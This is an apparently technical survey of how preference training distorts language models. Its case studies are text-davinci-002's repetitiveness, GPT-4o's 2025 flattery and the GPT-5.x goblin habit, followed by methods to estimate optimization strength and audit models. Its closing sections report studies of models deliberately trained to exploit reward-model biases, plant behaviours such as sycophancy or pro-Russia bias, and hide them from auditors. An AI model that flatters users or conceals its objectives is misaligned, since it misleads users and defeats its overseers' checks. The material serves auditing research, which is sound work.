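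Janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to bland answers about controversial topics in its fine-tuning data. But the sameness also appeared in a story about a lawyer working for a chatbot, in the style of the forum 4chan, where the narrator kept leaving soon after the story began. OpenAI's training data probably contained few such stories. Janus therefore wanted an explanation that also covered unfamiliar prompts, and named RLHF as the cause in the post's original title.

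It was a plausible guess, since reinforcement learning often makes a model's choices less varied. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, had also told Janus about a model that researchers there had accidentally over-optimized for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt was.

But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's index of models, as restated in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the company had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model-written samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Human preferences still influenced the model through the choice of samples.

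A clue had been public since January 2022, in a footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The announcement said that InstructGPT models had become the default for developers and described training them with RLHF, but the footnote added that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". The research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), uses the name InstructGPT only for models trained with reinforcement learning, so readers could easily assume that the deployed models were the ones in the paper. Janus had talked about the odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. Janus later suspected that their silence had wrongly seemed like confirmation.

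### The comparison with text-davinci-003

The correction left open whether RLHF would have produced the same behaviour. OpenAI did train its next model, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, which made a test possible. In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that this model did not settle on 97. On four prompts for random numbers, two of them from Janus's post, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than those of the two fine-tuned models.

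The 4chan story turned out to be weak evidence too. Davinci had no assistant training, yet someone left in six of its ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating themselves. However, the temperature was only 0.3, which favours common endings.

The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's answers nearly as varied as before, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The penalty is only a weak guarantee, because answers can become much less varied even at a small K, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

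The first version of the follow-up used davinci as the base model, but text-davinci-002 descends from code-davinci-002, as *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) records. On one prompt, davinci's choices had appeared the least varied of all. Switching to code-davinci-002 removed that result but changed the other observations little.

A more serious objection concerned the measure, next-token entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. This works for a random number, where the next token is the whole answer, but it can fail for a story. A model that steers every plot to a wedding party may still have many possible words at each step, so its entropy would look normal. Work on the follow-up had included comparing whole answers with an embedding model, but this was dropped because similar answers came out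 far apart.

One reader also reported that poems from text-davinci-003 were much more alike than those from text-davinci-002, which varied less than davinci's. This was an impression from long use, not a measurement, but it concerned a kind of sameness that next-token entropy can miss.

RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. If RLHF-trained models wrote the highly rated samples, text-davinci-002 could have copied their sameness. According to the follow-up, this is unlikely because text-davinci-003 had RLHF and did not collapse on the number prompts. But text-davinci-003 came later, so it can't have written those samples, and the index entry doesn't identify the models that did. OpenAI then began withdrawing public access to code-davinci-002, the base model that outsiders needed for a better comparison.

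### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated users' doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

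Because the emergency fix changed the system prompt, the old prompt seemed an obvious cause. It had included an instruction to match the user's vibe, and the new one included an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who published a comparison of the two, later added that OpenAI had ruled out the old phrase as the cause. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction can evidently reduce a habit that came from training, so the success of such a fix is little evidence of where the habit came from.

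OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that a user quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, the company gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

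The covariance rule shows how this can happen without any increase in tilt strength. If a developer adds two signals with weights w₁ and w₂, the reward gap of the total is

total gap = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂.

Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers one point lower than other answers, and the thumbs signal scores them two points higher. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.) With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattering answers score 0.7 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they score 0.2 points higher. At a tilt strength of 3, flattery that starts in 20% of answers falls to 3% with the first weights and rises to 31% with the second. Training harder with the first weights would reduce flattery further.

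The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that users of this version were also more likely to return each day. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The investigation also found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone considered it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

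The thumbs signal and the user trial shared a weakness. Both measured users' approval, so a taste for flattery would distort both.

OpenAI's account is better evidence than any outsider's guess because the company knew what it had changed, but the account is incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI concluded more firmly in private that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

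OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A signal that OpenAI added in April can't explain flattery in a March model. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI already used thumbs data to teach its models, according to the first explanation. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe thinks the April update was the first to use this data as an additional reward. The same article quotes John Pressman's complaint that OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to know what had happened.

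### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that by March 2026 some users were complaining about goblins in almost every conversation. In late April people noticed that OpenAI's published instructions for Codex, its coding agent, told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

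The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected guesses about the cause. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Another guess was that heavy reinforcement learning on code had taught the model to talk like programmers who call strange bugs "cursed".

The post also describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models, with ten answers to each prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post concludes that this evidence counts against RLHF as the cause and slightly favours a link with coding.

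OpenAI soon published its own investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traced the habit to a reward. The company had first looked into the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but it wasn't especially alarmed. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, it compared traffic across the personality settings that users can choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

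This narrowed the search to one setting but left several possible causes. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which could lead to mentions of goblins without any special training. People who chose the setting might also have talked more about fantasy games. Traffic data alone couldn't distinguish these explanations from a fault in the reward.

OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers from its training records that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task, and looked at how each reward signal had scored them. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This is direct evidence of a positive reward gap, and users' interests can't explain it because the answers were to the same tasks. OpenAI did not report the size of the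 gap.

Alexander had been roughly right that training had amplified a taste for goblins, though OpenAI didn't say in its account whether human raters contributed. The hour of sampling had given evidence against this, probably because it tested the wrong behaviour. The habit was to use creatures as metaphors in playful answers, but most of the tests were requests to name a creature or give an opinion of one, and none used the Nerdy prompt.

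### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This resembles the arithmetic experiment described earlier, in which a habit rewarded on some prompts carried over to others where it was not rewarded.

OpenAI describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. If a reward has made a word more common in those answers, the next model learns the word by imitation and can produce it even more often in its own training. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

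This feedback loop can make several rounds of moderate training look like one very strong round. Suppose each generation's training triples the odds of a word that starts in one answer in 1,000. Each generation would end near 0.3% if it began with fresh examples at the original rate. But if each begins where the previous one ended, the third ends at about 2.6%, or 27 times the original odds. A tester who assumed a single round of training would then estimate a tilt three times too strong. Real loops should be weaker, since developers reuse only some of a model's answers.

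The history of GPT-5.5 is consistent with such a loop. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creatures then appeared less often in GPT-5.4 Thinking's output. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but goblins and gremlins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how such habits spread. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using one of 15 system prompts each time, then tested each resulting model under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but when it was learned under some other prompts, it mostly appeared only under the training prompt. They repeated this with three more habits, including sycophancy.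 The further a training prompt moved a model's internal activations from their default state, the less the habit tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

In one set of runs, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under a playful persona used in training than under the other prompts on average. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that mentions rose at nearly the same relative pace everywhere, because a rise from 10% to 20% and one from 0.1% to 0.2% are both doublings. Nerdy responses still contained far more goblins than the rest.

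Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training without a special prompt made later habits spread more widely, even when the two rounds taught different habits. So goblins in ordinary fine-tuning examples could have taught the habit directly and also made it spread more easily from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so they show that this could happen but not how much it mattered in GPT-5.5.

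### Why "too much optimization" is an imprecise diagnosis

Human preferences, or a reward that stood in for them, contributed to all three habits, so critics who blamed preferences in general would have been roughly right each time. "Too much optimization" is a narrower claim, and it implies that the developer should have trained less hard on the same reward.

Text-davinci-002 was not trained with reinforcement learning, so there was none to shorten, and the obvious remedy would have been more varied training examples. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's flattery points to the choice and weighting of rewards. Less training on the new mixture of rewards might have limited the flattery, but so would more training on a mixture that discouraged it. Weaker optimisation toward the reward would have slowed the growth of the goblin habit, but the habit would still have been rewarded, and the goblins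 would still have been in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples.

The GPT-4o update does resemble over-optimization in one respect, because users' approval in testing went up while the assistant got worse. But OpenAI didn't publish K or the scores of successive checkpoints, either for that update or for the models that mentioned goblins, so outsiders can't tell whether stopping training earlier would have produced a better model.

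The records also established more in some cases than in others. The index entry for text-davinci-002 disproved the guess about RLHF but didn't identify what had made the answers so repetitive. OpenAI's list of changes to GPT-4o narrowed the likely causes to a few changes that the company had introduced together. OpenAI measured how a particular reward scored a particular habit only in the goblin case. Even there, it removed the reward and filtered the training data in the same repair, and it didn't publish a comparison showing how much each had contributed.

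## Estimating optimization strength from a model's answers

An outsider can't determine the tilt strength t from a deployed model's answers alone, even in principle. Someone who also has the reference model can put a lower limit on K, the distance the model moved from that reference, and can sometimes estimate it. Judging whether the training went too far also requires a measure of quality.

### Why answers don't reveal the tilt strength

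The tilting formula that Shapira and colleagues use contains t and the reward r only as a product, t × r. If a developer doubles every reward and halves t, the ideal trained model gives every answer the same probability as before, so no one can distinguish the two settings from the model's answers, however many they sample.

If a symptom rose from 20% of answers to 65%, the log-odds formula implies that the tilt strength t times the reward gap is about 2. That product could come from, for example, a tilt strength of 1 and a gap of 2, or a tilt strength of 10 and a gap of 0.2. If the rewards accurately reflect the judges' preferences, a gap of 2 means that judges picked the symptomatic answer 88% of the time, and light training on badly biased judgments produced the habit. A gap of 0.2 means that they picked it 55% of the time, and hard training turned a slight bias into a habit. The complaint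 that a developer trained too hard fits the second case much better than the first.

Measuring more symptoms doesn't help determine t, because each symptom has its own unknown gap. Five symptoms give five measured changes, but the five gaps and t make six unknowns. Where the log-odds formula holds, the ratios between the gaps can still be calculated from the changes. If the log-odds of flattery rose by 2 and those of hedging by 1, the gap for flattery was twice the gap for hedging.

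Even this assumes the outsider knows how common each symptom was before preference training. If the reference model had shown the symptom in 40% of answers instead of 20%, a final rate of 65% would require a product of only about 1.

To find t, an outsider needs separate information about the scale of the reward. The judges' win rates are one possible source, since the Bradley-Terry formula converts them into reward gaps. The earlier estimate of the tilt needed to explain Llama 3.2's overuse of "underscore" used this conversion, with volunteers in place of Meta's raters. A developer may rescale the rewards before training, which changes t without changing the model.

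### The least that a model must have moved

An outsider who can sample from both the trained model and its reference can calculate a minimum for K. The calculation uses a standard result called the data-processing inequality: sorting answers into categories can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities of this kind to bound how far best-of-n sampling moves a model. Applied to a symptom with a share of p in the reference model and q in the trained model, the result is

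K ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the worked example, p is 20% and q is 64.9% before rounding, so K must be at least 0.47 nats. The true K equals this minimum only if training changed the balance between symptomatic and other answers and nothing else. In general,

K = minimum + q × K₁ + (1 − q) × K₀,

where K₁ is the divergence among symptomatic answers and K₀ the divergence among the rest. Neither has an upper limit that the symptom's rate could reveal. Suppose training also confined the model, within each group, to a set of answers that had made up only a thousandth of that group's probability. K₁ and K₀ would then each be log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and K would be 7.4. The symptom would still appear in 65% of answers.

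The minimum can be loose even when the outsider knows the method. For best-of-n with n = 3, the upper bound from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* is 0.43 nats, so a K of 0.47 requires at least four draws. Simple counting shows that the developer must have used at least five, because best-of-n can return a symptomatic answer only if at least one draw is symptomatic, which happens 59% of the time with four draws and 67% with five.

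Measuring more symptoms doesn't help estimate t, but it can raise the minimum for K. If two symptoms are independent both before and after training, and each rises from 20% to 65%, the minimum doubles to 0.95 nats. If the symptoms aren't independent, the outsider can count how often each combination occurs and sum q log(q/p) over the combinations, where p and q are a combination's frequencies before and after training. With too few samples, though, chance differences in the frequencies of rare combinations will inflate the result.

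Pooling different kinds of prompts can completely hide a change in the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, the model learned to hedge more on medicine and less on trivia, but its overall hedging rate stayed at 50%, which gives a minimum KL divergence of zero. Measuring the two topics separately gives a minimum of 0.50 nats at a tilt strength of 3.

The calculation also needs the right reference model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, note that many well-known models, including Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen, were released without the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint that preceded preference training. An outsider can substitute the base model, but the result covers all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3's Think line, which lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, that would wrongly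 suggest that preference training had a large effect.

### Estimating K from token probabilities

An outsider with both models' parameters can estimate K itself. The simplest way is to sample answers from the trained model, calculate each answer's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and with few samples it can even be negative, although the true K never is.

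Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise in KL estimates by using every possible next token instead of only the sampled one. Suppose that only two words are possible at some point in an answer, and that the trained model gives one of them, "certainly", a probability of 90% while the reference model gives it 50%. The simple method gives log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 if the trained model picks "certainly" and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 if it picks the other word. The improved method gives the exact average, 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37. It does this at every position, adds up the results over the answer, and averages the totals over many sampled answers. The result can't be negative, and the method takes little extra computation because both models calculate all the token probabilities anyway.

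The test used GPT-2, a small early model, after it had been trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. K was 6.76 nats. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the simple estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the improved one 0.11.

A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, did much worse. It adds a correction, π₀/π − 1, to each sampled log-ratio so that no single estimate is negative. With one sample per prompt, it averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The correction becomes very large when the trained model writes something, such as a negative review, that is far more likely under the reference model. An outsider comparing published values of K therefore needs to know which estimator produced them.

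Answer length also affects K, because K is summed over tokens. A model that diverges from its reference by 0.05 nats per token has a K of 5 if its answers are 100 tokens long and 20 if they are 400 tokens long.

The probabilities from both models contain more information than K. Under the relation that DPO uses, the difference in log(π/π₀) between two answers to the same prompt equals t times the difference in their rewards. An outsider could compute this product for any such pair and still not know t.

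### Why K doesn't show whether training went too far

In the illustrative reinforcement learning curves given earlier, one proxy reward produced its best model at a K of 7.4 nats, and a slightly better proxy did so at 20.1. If the outsider finds that K is exactly 12 nats, the model would be past its best point if it was trained on the first proxy, but short of it if it was trained on the second.

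Two models can also have the same K and different rewards, depending on how they were trained. Amini and colleagues trained 36 versions of GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, using the same reward and a range of KL penalties. Half of the runs used the simple estimator of K during training and half used the improved one. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and K, 76% came from the runs with the improved estimator.

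A developer's own training statistics may not settle the question either. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' win rates with how accurately each model's implied reward ranked pairs of answers. They found little or no relationship for DPO and a related loss, SLiC. They found a weak one for IPO, but it disappeared among models of the same size, because it arose only from larger models doing better on both measures. Training loss did not predict win rates any better.

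### Recovering the reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. If it could recover the reward at its original scale, an outsider could work out t.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text, by fitting a single linear layer to a language model's internal representation of each text. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84% and 89%.

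These figures make the result look like stronger evidence than it is. In the main experiment, the researchers seem to have fitted the rewards to labelled sentences from a public dataset, as stand-ins for the output of a perfectly trained model. A reward fitted to such sentences would learn to recognize toxicity regardless of how the models were trained.

The scale of the recovered rewards was also arbitrary. The researchers saved the smaller model's reward after each of 60 fitting passes, and eight of these rewards that classified text about equally well gave scores of different sizes. On average, non-toxic text scored 10 points higher than toxic text under the smaller model's recovered reward and 26 points higher under the larger model's. Using these gaps to measure training strength would give the wrong answer, because training had cut the smaller model's rate of toxic output on one test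 from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the larger model's only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The researchers had also set a larger minimum margin when fitting the larger model's reward, which may explain some of the difference between the gaps.

Joselowitz and colleagues regard the ambiguity as useful, because it gives an auditor several plausible interpretations of a model's goals. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to reduce it. Their method takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from a baseline, and assumes that

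P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(α × [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]),

where y₁ is the trained model's answer and R is the reward to be found. Instead of a single R, the method estimates a probability distribution over possible ones.

The researchers fix α in advance, which sets the scale of R. If the baseline is the reference model and training reached the ideal tilt, then given one answer from each model, the odds that y₁ rather than y₂ came from the trained model are exp(t × [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]). The best-fitting R is therefore t × r/α. Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the method would recover only the product of t and the reward.

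Within those units, the range of plausible rewards shrank as Bou and colleagues added data over five rounds, starting each round from the previous one's result. When they trained a new model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing incoherent text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original classifier had.

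The method was less successful on helpfulness, which is closer to what developers of chat assistants reward. It identified the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion barely helped. An outsider looking for small gaps in favour of flattery or length would probably need a more accurate reward.

### Turning the strength up and down

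An investigator who has both models can vary the strength of preference training and see how a symptom changes. This requires only relative strengths, so it doesn't matter that t is unknown. Checkpoints saved during training provide a range of strengths, but only up to the point where the run stopped. Two other methods can reach greater strengths.

The first comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. In the ideal case, the ratio π/π₀ is proportional to exp(t × r), so raising it to a power λ multiplies the tilt strength by λ:

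π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^λ.

A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 gives a model with twice the tilt. To generate text, a program runs both models and combines their raw scores for each possible next token as λ × trained score + (1 − λ) × reference score. This token-by-token method only approximates the formula for whole answers, and it needs twice the time and memory of running one model. The table shows the formula's predictions for the symptom that rose from 20% to 65%.

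| λ | Tilt strength if the gap is 1 | Tilt strength if the gap is 2 | Share of answers with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 93% |

Both explanations predict the same curve, so the experiment can't recover t, but it can show whether preference training caused the symptom. If the rate is already 65% at λ = 0 and stays there, an earlier stage caused it. If the rate falls at first and then rises, rare high-scoring answers may be causing the reversal, as in the earlier example.

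Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by training separate models at each strength. In the simplest test, the reward depended only on whether a summary was 40 to 50 tokens long. The realigned and retrained models produced summaries with similar length distributions, and summary quality fell as the length reward rose. The two kinds of model also had similar win rates on summaries of Reddit posts, even at λ above 1, where the method extrapolates beyond the trained model.

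The Reddit experiment also shows how to tell whether training went too far without knowing t or K. The investigator measures quality at several values of λ and finds where it peaks. Google's PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred summaries from models with λ above 1, so the original training had been too weak by that standard. In another experiment, λ below 1 gave better results, so the training had been too strong. But if the judge shares a bias with the reward, such as a preference for long answers, the peak will appear at too high a λ.

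The paper gives examples of other symptoms only as illustrations. One model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy without adding anything. It invented content at low λ, did the task well at λ = 2, and copied the arguments word for word with stray characters mixed in at λ = 5. A chat model gave instructions for making a fake credit card at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1, but its warnings became garbled at λ = 10. Liu and colleagues attribute the copying to exploitation of the reward. The garbled text could have the same cause or come from the token-by-token approximation, and neither example includes a retrained model for comparison. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a later method that also adjusts a finished model by mixing the two models' scores.

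Zheng and colleagues change the parameters instead. Their method, ExPO, takes the difference between the trained model's parameters and the reference model's, and moves further in the same direction:

new parameters = trained + α × (trained − reference).

With α between 0.1 and 0.5 (unrelated to the α in the Bayesian method), the method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores of all 12 open models tested, by up to 4.5 points. The researchers conclude that most open models had not been trained optimally, which conflicts with the idea that developers routinely overdo preference training. Some of the improvement probably came from longer answers, though, since one model's ordinary win rate rose by 10.1 points and its length-controlled rate by only 2.4.

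A controlled experiment started from one fine-tuned model and ran DPO on different fractions of a 61,000-pair preference dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| Share of the pairs used | After DPO | After DPO and ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating the model trained on 20% of the data beat ordinary training on all of it. The model trained on 40% gained little from extrapolation, and its answers became much longer even at a small α. Training on the 20% set with a higher learning rate or for more epochs had a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to favour longer answers, and that extrapolation therefore amplified length more than quality.

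A sharp increase in length under slight extrapolation may not be a reliable sign of heavy training. The gain from extrapolation did not fall steadily as the amount of data increased, and the models tested all shared the same preference data and starting point. An investigator also needs the reference checkpoint that the model was directly trained from. Extrapolation made results worse when the pair was a base model and its supervised fine-tuned version, and it didn't help with two separately trained chat models.

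### How to test a predictor of training strength

No published study seems to have tested whether a program can predict the strength of a model's preference training from its answers. Related work has instead applied a known training pressure and studied the habits it produces. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) wanted to explain dense writing in recent models, so they fine-tuned a language model under a penalty for length. The model learned to save tokens by choosing the shorter of two ways to express the same meaning, and this preference carried over to some constructions it had not practised.

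A study to estimate optimization strength from a model's answers would train many models at known tilt strengths, say 1, 3, 10 and 30, and save checkpoints along the way. It would repeat this under several recipes with different fine-tuning examples, judges, reward models and training algorithms. For each model, the researchers would record K, measure the symptoms on a fixed set of prompts, and have people who took no part in the training rate the answers. They would then fit separate predictors for t, for K and for whether quality had passed its peak.

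The decisive test would use a recipe that was not used to train the predictor. Testing on held-out runs from a familiar recipe would be too easy, because the predictor could learn that recipe's reward gaps and starting rates. Suppose it was trained on models in which a symptom started at 20% of answers and had a reward gap of 1. For a new model with the symptom in 65% of its answers, it would estimate a tilt strength of 2. If the new recipe's gap were 0.5, the correct estimate would be 4. If the gap were negative, harder training would make the symptom rarer, and the predictor would rank the new models in reverse order.

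The study should also include models that have the symptoms but had no preference training, such as student models trained to imitate a heavily optimized teacher and models trained only with verifiable rewards. If a predictor gives these models high estimates of preference training, it is detecting the symptoms without distinguishing their cause.

Researchers could first try the test on existing kinds of experiment, such as the 63 combinations of loss, penalty and model size that Rafailov and colleagues tested. They could fit a predictor to models trained with two of the three losses and test it on models trained with the third. Success would be encouraging but limited, since all the models in the main experiment learned to summarize Reddit posts from the same preferences.

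To count as successful, a predictor should beat two simple baselines on unseen recipes: guessing the average K of the training models, and predicting K from answer length alone. Its 90% intervals should also contain the true K about 90% of the time. Running the test with and without the reference model's answers would show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where the model started.

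## What audits with limited access can find

An auditor can learn something about a model's training without estimating how strong that training was, by asking narrower questions such as whether the model has a particular habit or whether its developer trained it on particular data. Researchers have tested how well auditors answer such questions by building models whose training they controlled.

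### What each level of access allows

Ordinary users have black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes this from white-box access (to a model's weights, or parameters, and its activations) and outside-the-box access (to training methods, data, documentation and internal test results). *Access Denied* (2025) places grey-box access between black-box and white-box, and some researchers use that term for access to token probabilities. The labels aren't consistent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure as part of white-box access, so a reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" can't tell whether the auditors saw how the developer had trained the model.

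| The auditor has | What the auditor can test | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | How often a symptom appears, and on which prompts | The starting rate and the reason for any change |
| Token probabilities | Shifts too small to show up in a sample of answers | The same |
| Weights | Activations, and the effect of further fine-tuning | The starting point |
| Weights and the reference model | K, and how a symptom responds to more or less tilt | The reward |
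| Training data and records | Which reward favoured the symptom, and at which stage it grew | Little, if the records are complete |

Token probabilities mainly save auditors effort. Suppose an update raises the chance that a model opens its answer with "Certainly" from 2% to 3%. An auditor who could only read answers would need about 3,800 of them from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An auditor with token probabilities can read both percentages directly for any given prompt.

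An auditor who has the weights from before and after a training stage can try to infer what the developer trained on. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying which prompts were used in verifiable-reward training. The method measures how much the model's success rate and distribution of answers changed on each prompt. Given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the method picked out the training prompt about 80% of the time. It did worse on prompts the model could already solve, because training had little left to change.

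The researchers say their task doesn't directly extend to preference training, because the auditor must be able to check whether an answer earned the reward. They describe an older method, PREMIA, that works on preference data. It checks whether training raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. But the auditor needs a candidate pair to test, and the result applies only to that pair, so it wouldn't show how hard the developer had trained on the data as a whole.

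### A model trained to please reward models

The experiment closest to over-optimization is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know what the first team had done, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

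Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. One failure among four teams can't show how much the data mattered, because teams also differ in skill and luck. Still, the result fits the goblin case, in which OpenAI used traffic figures to narrow the search and reward records to identify the cause.

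### Fifty-six models with planted habits

A contest between human teams is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI investigator, which examines 56 models. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests.

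To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Because the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to, using either supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, a method that also uses examples of what to avoid.

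The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could set system prompts and hold conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
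| Forcing the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the weights, but they require more control over the input than most chat products offer. They also needed a second model to write varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

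Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to disclose their faults, but lowered it by about four points on models trained with KTO. Output from the models altered to be "honest" often included false reports of faults, and the investigator wasted time on these. More access can therefore make an audit worse if the auditor can't tell real evidence from false leads.

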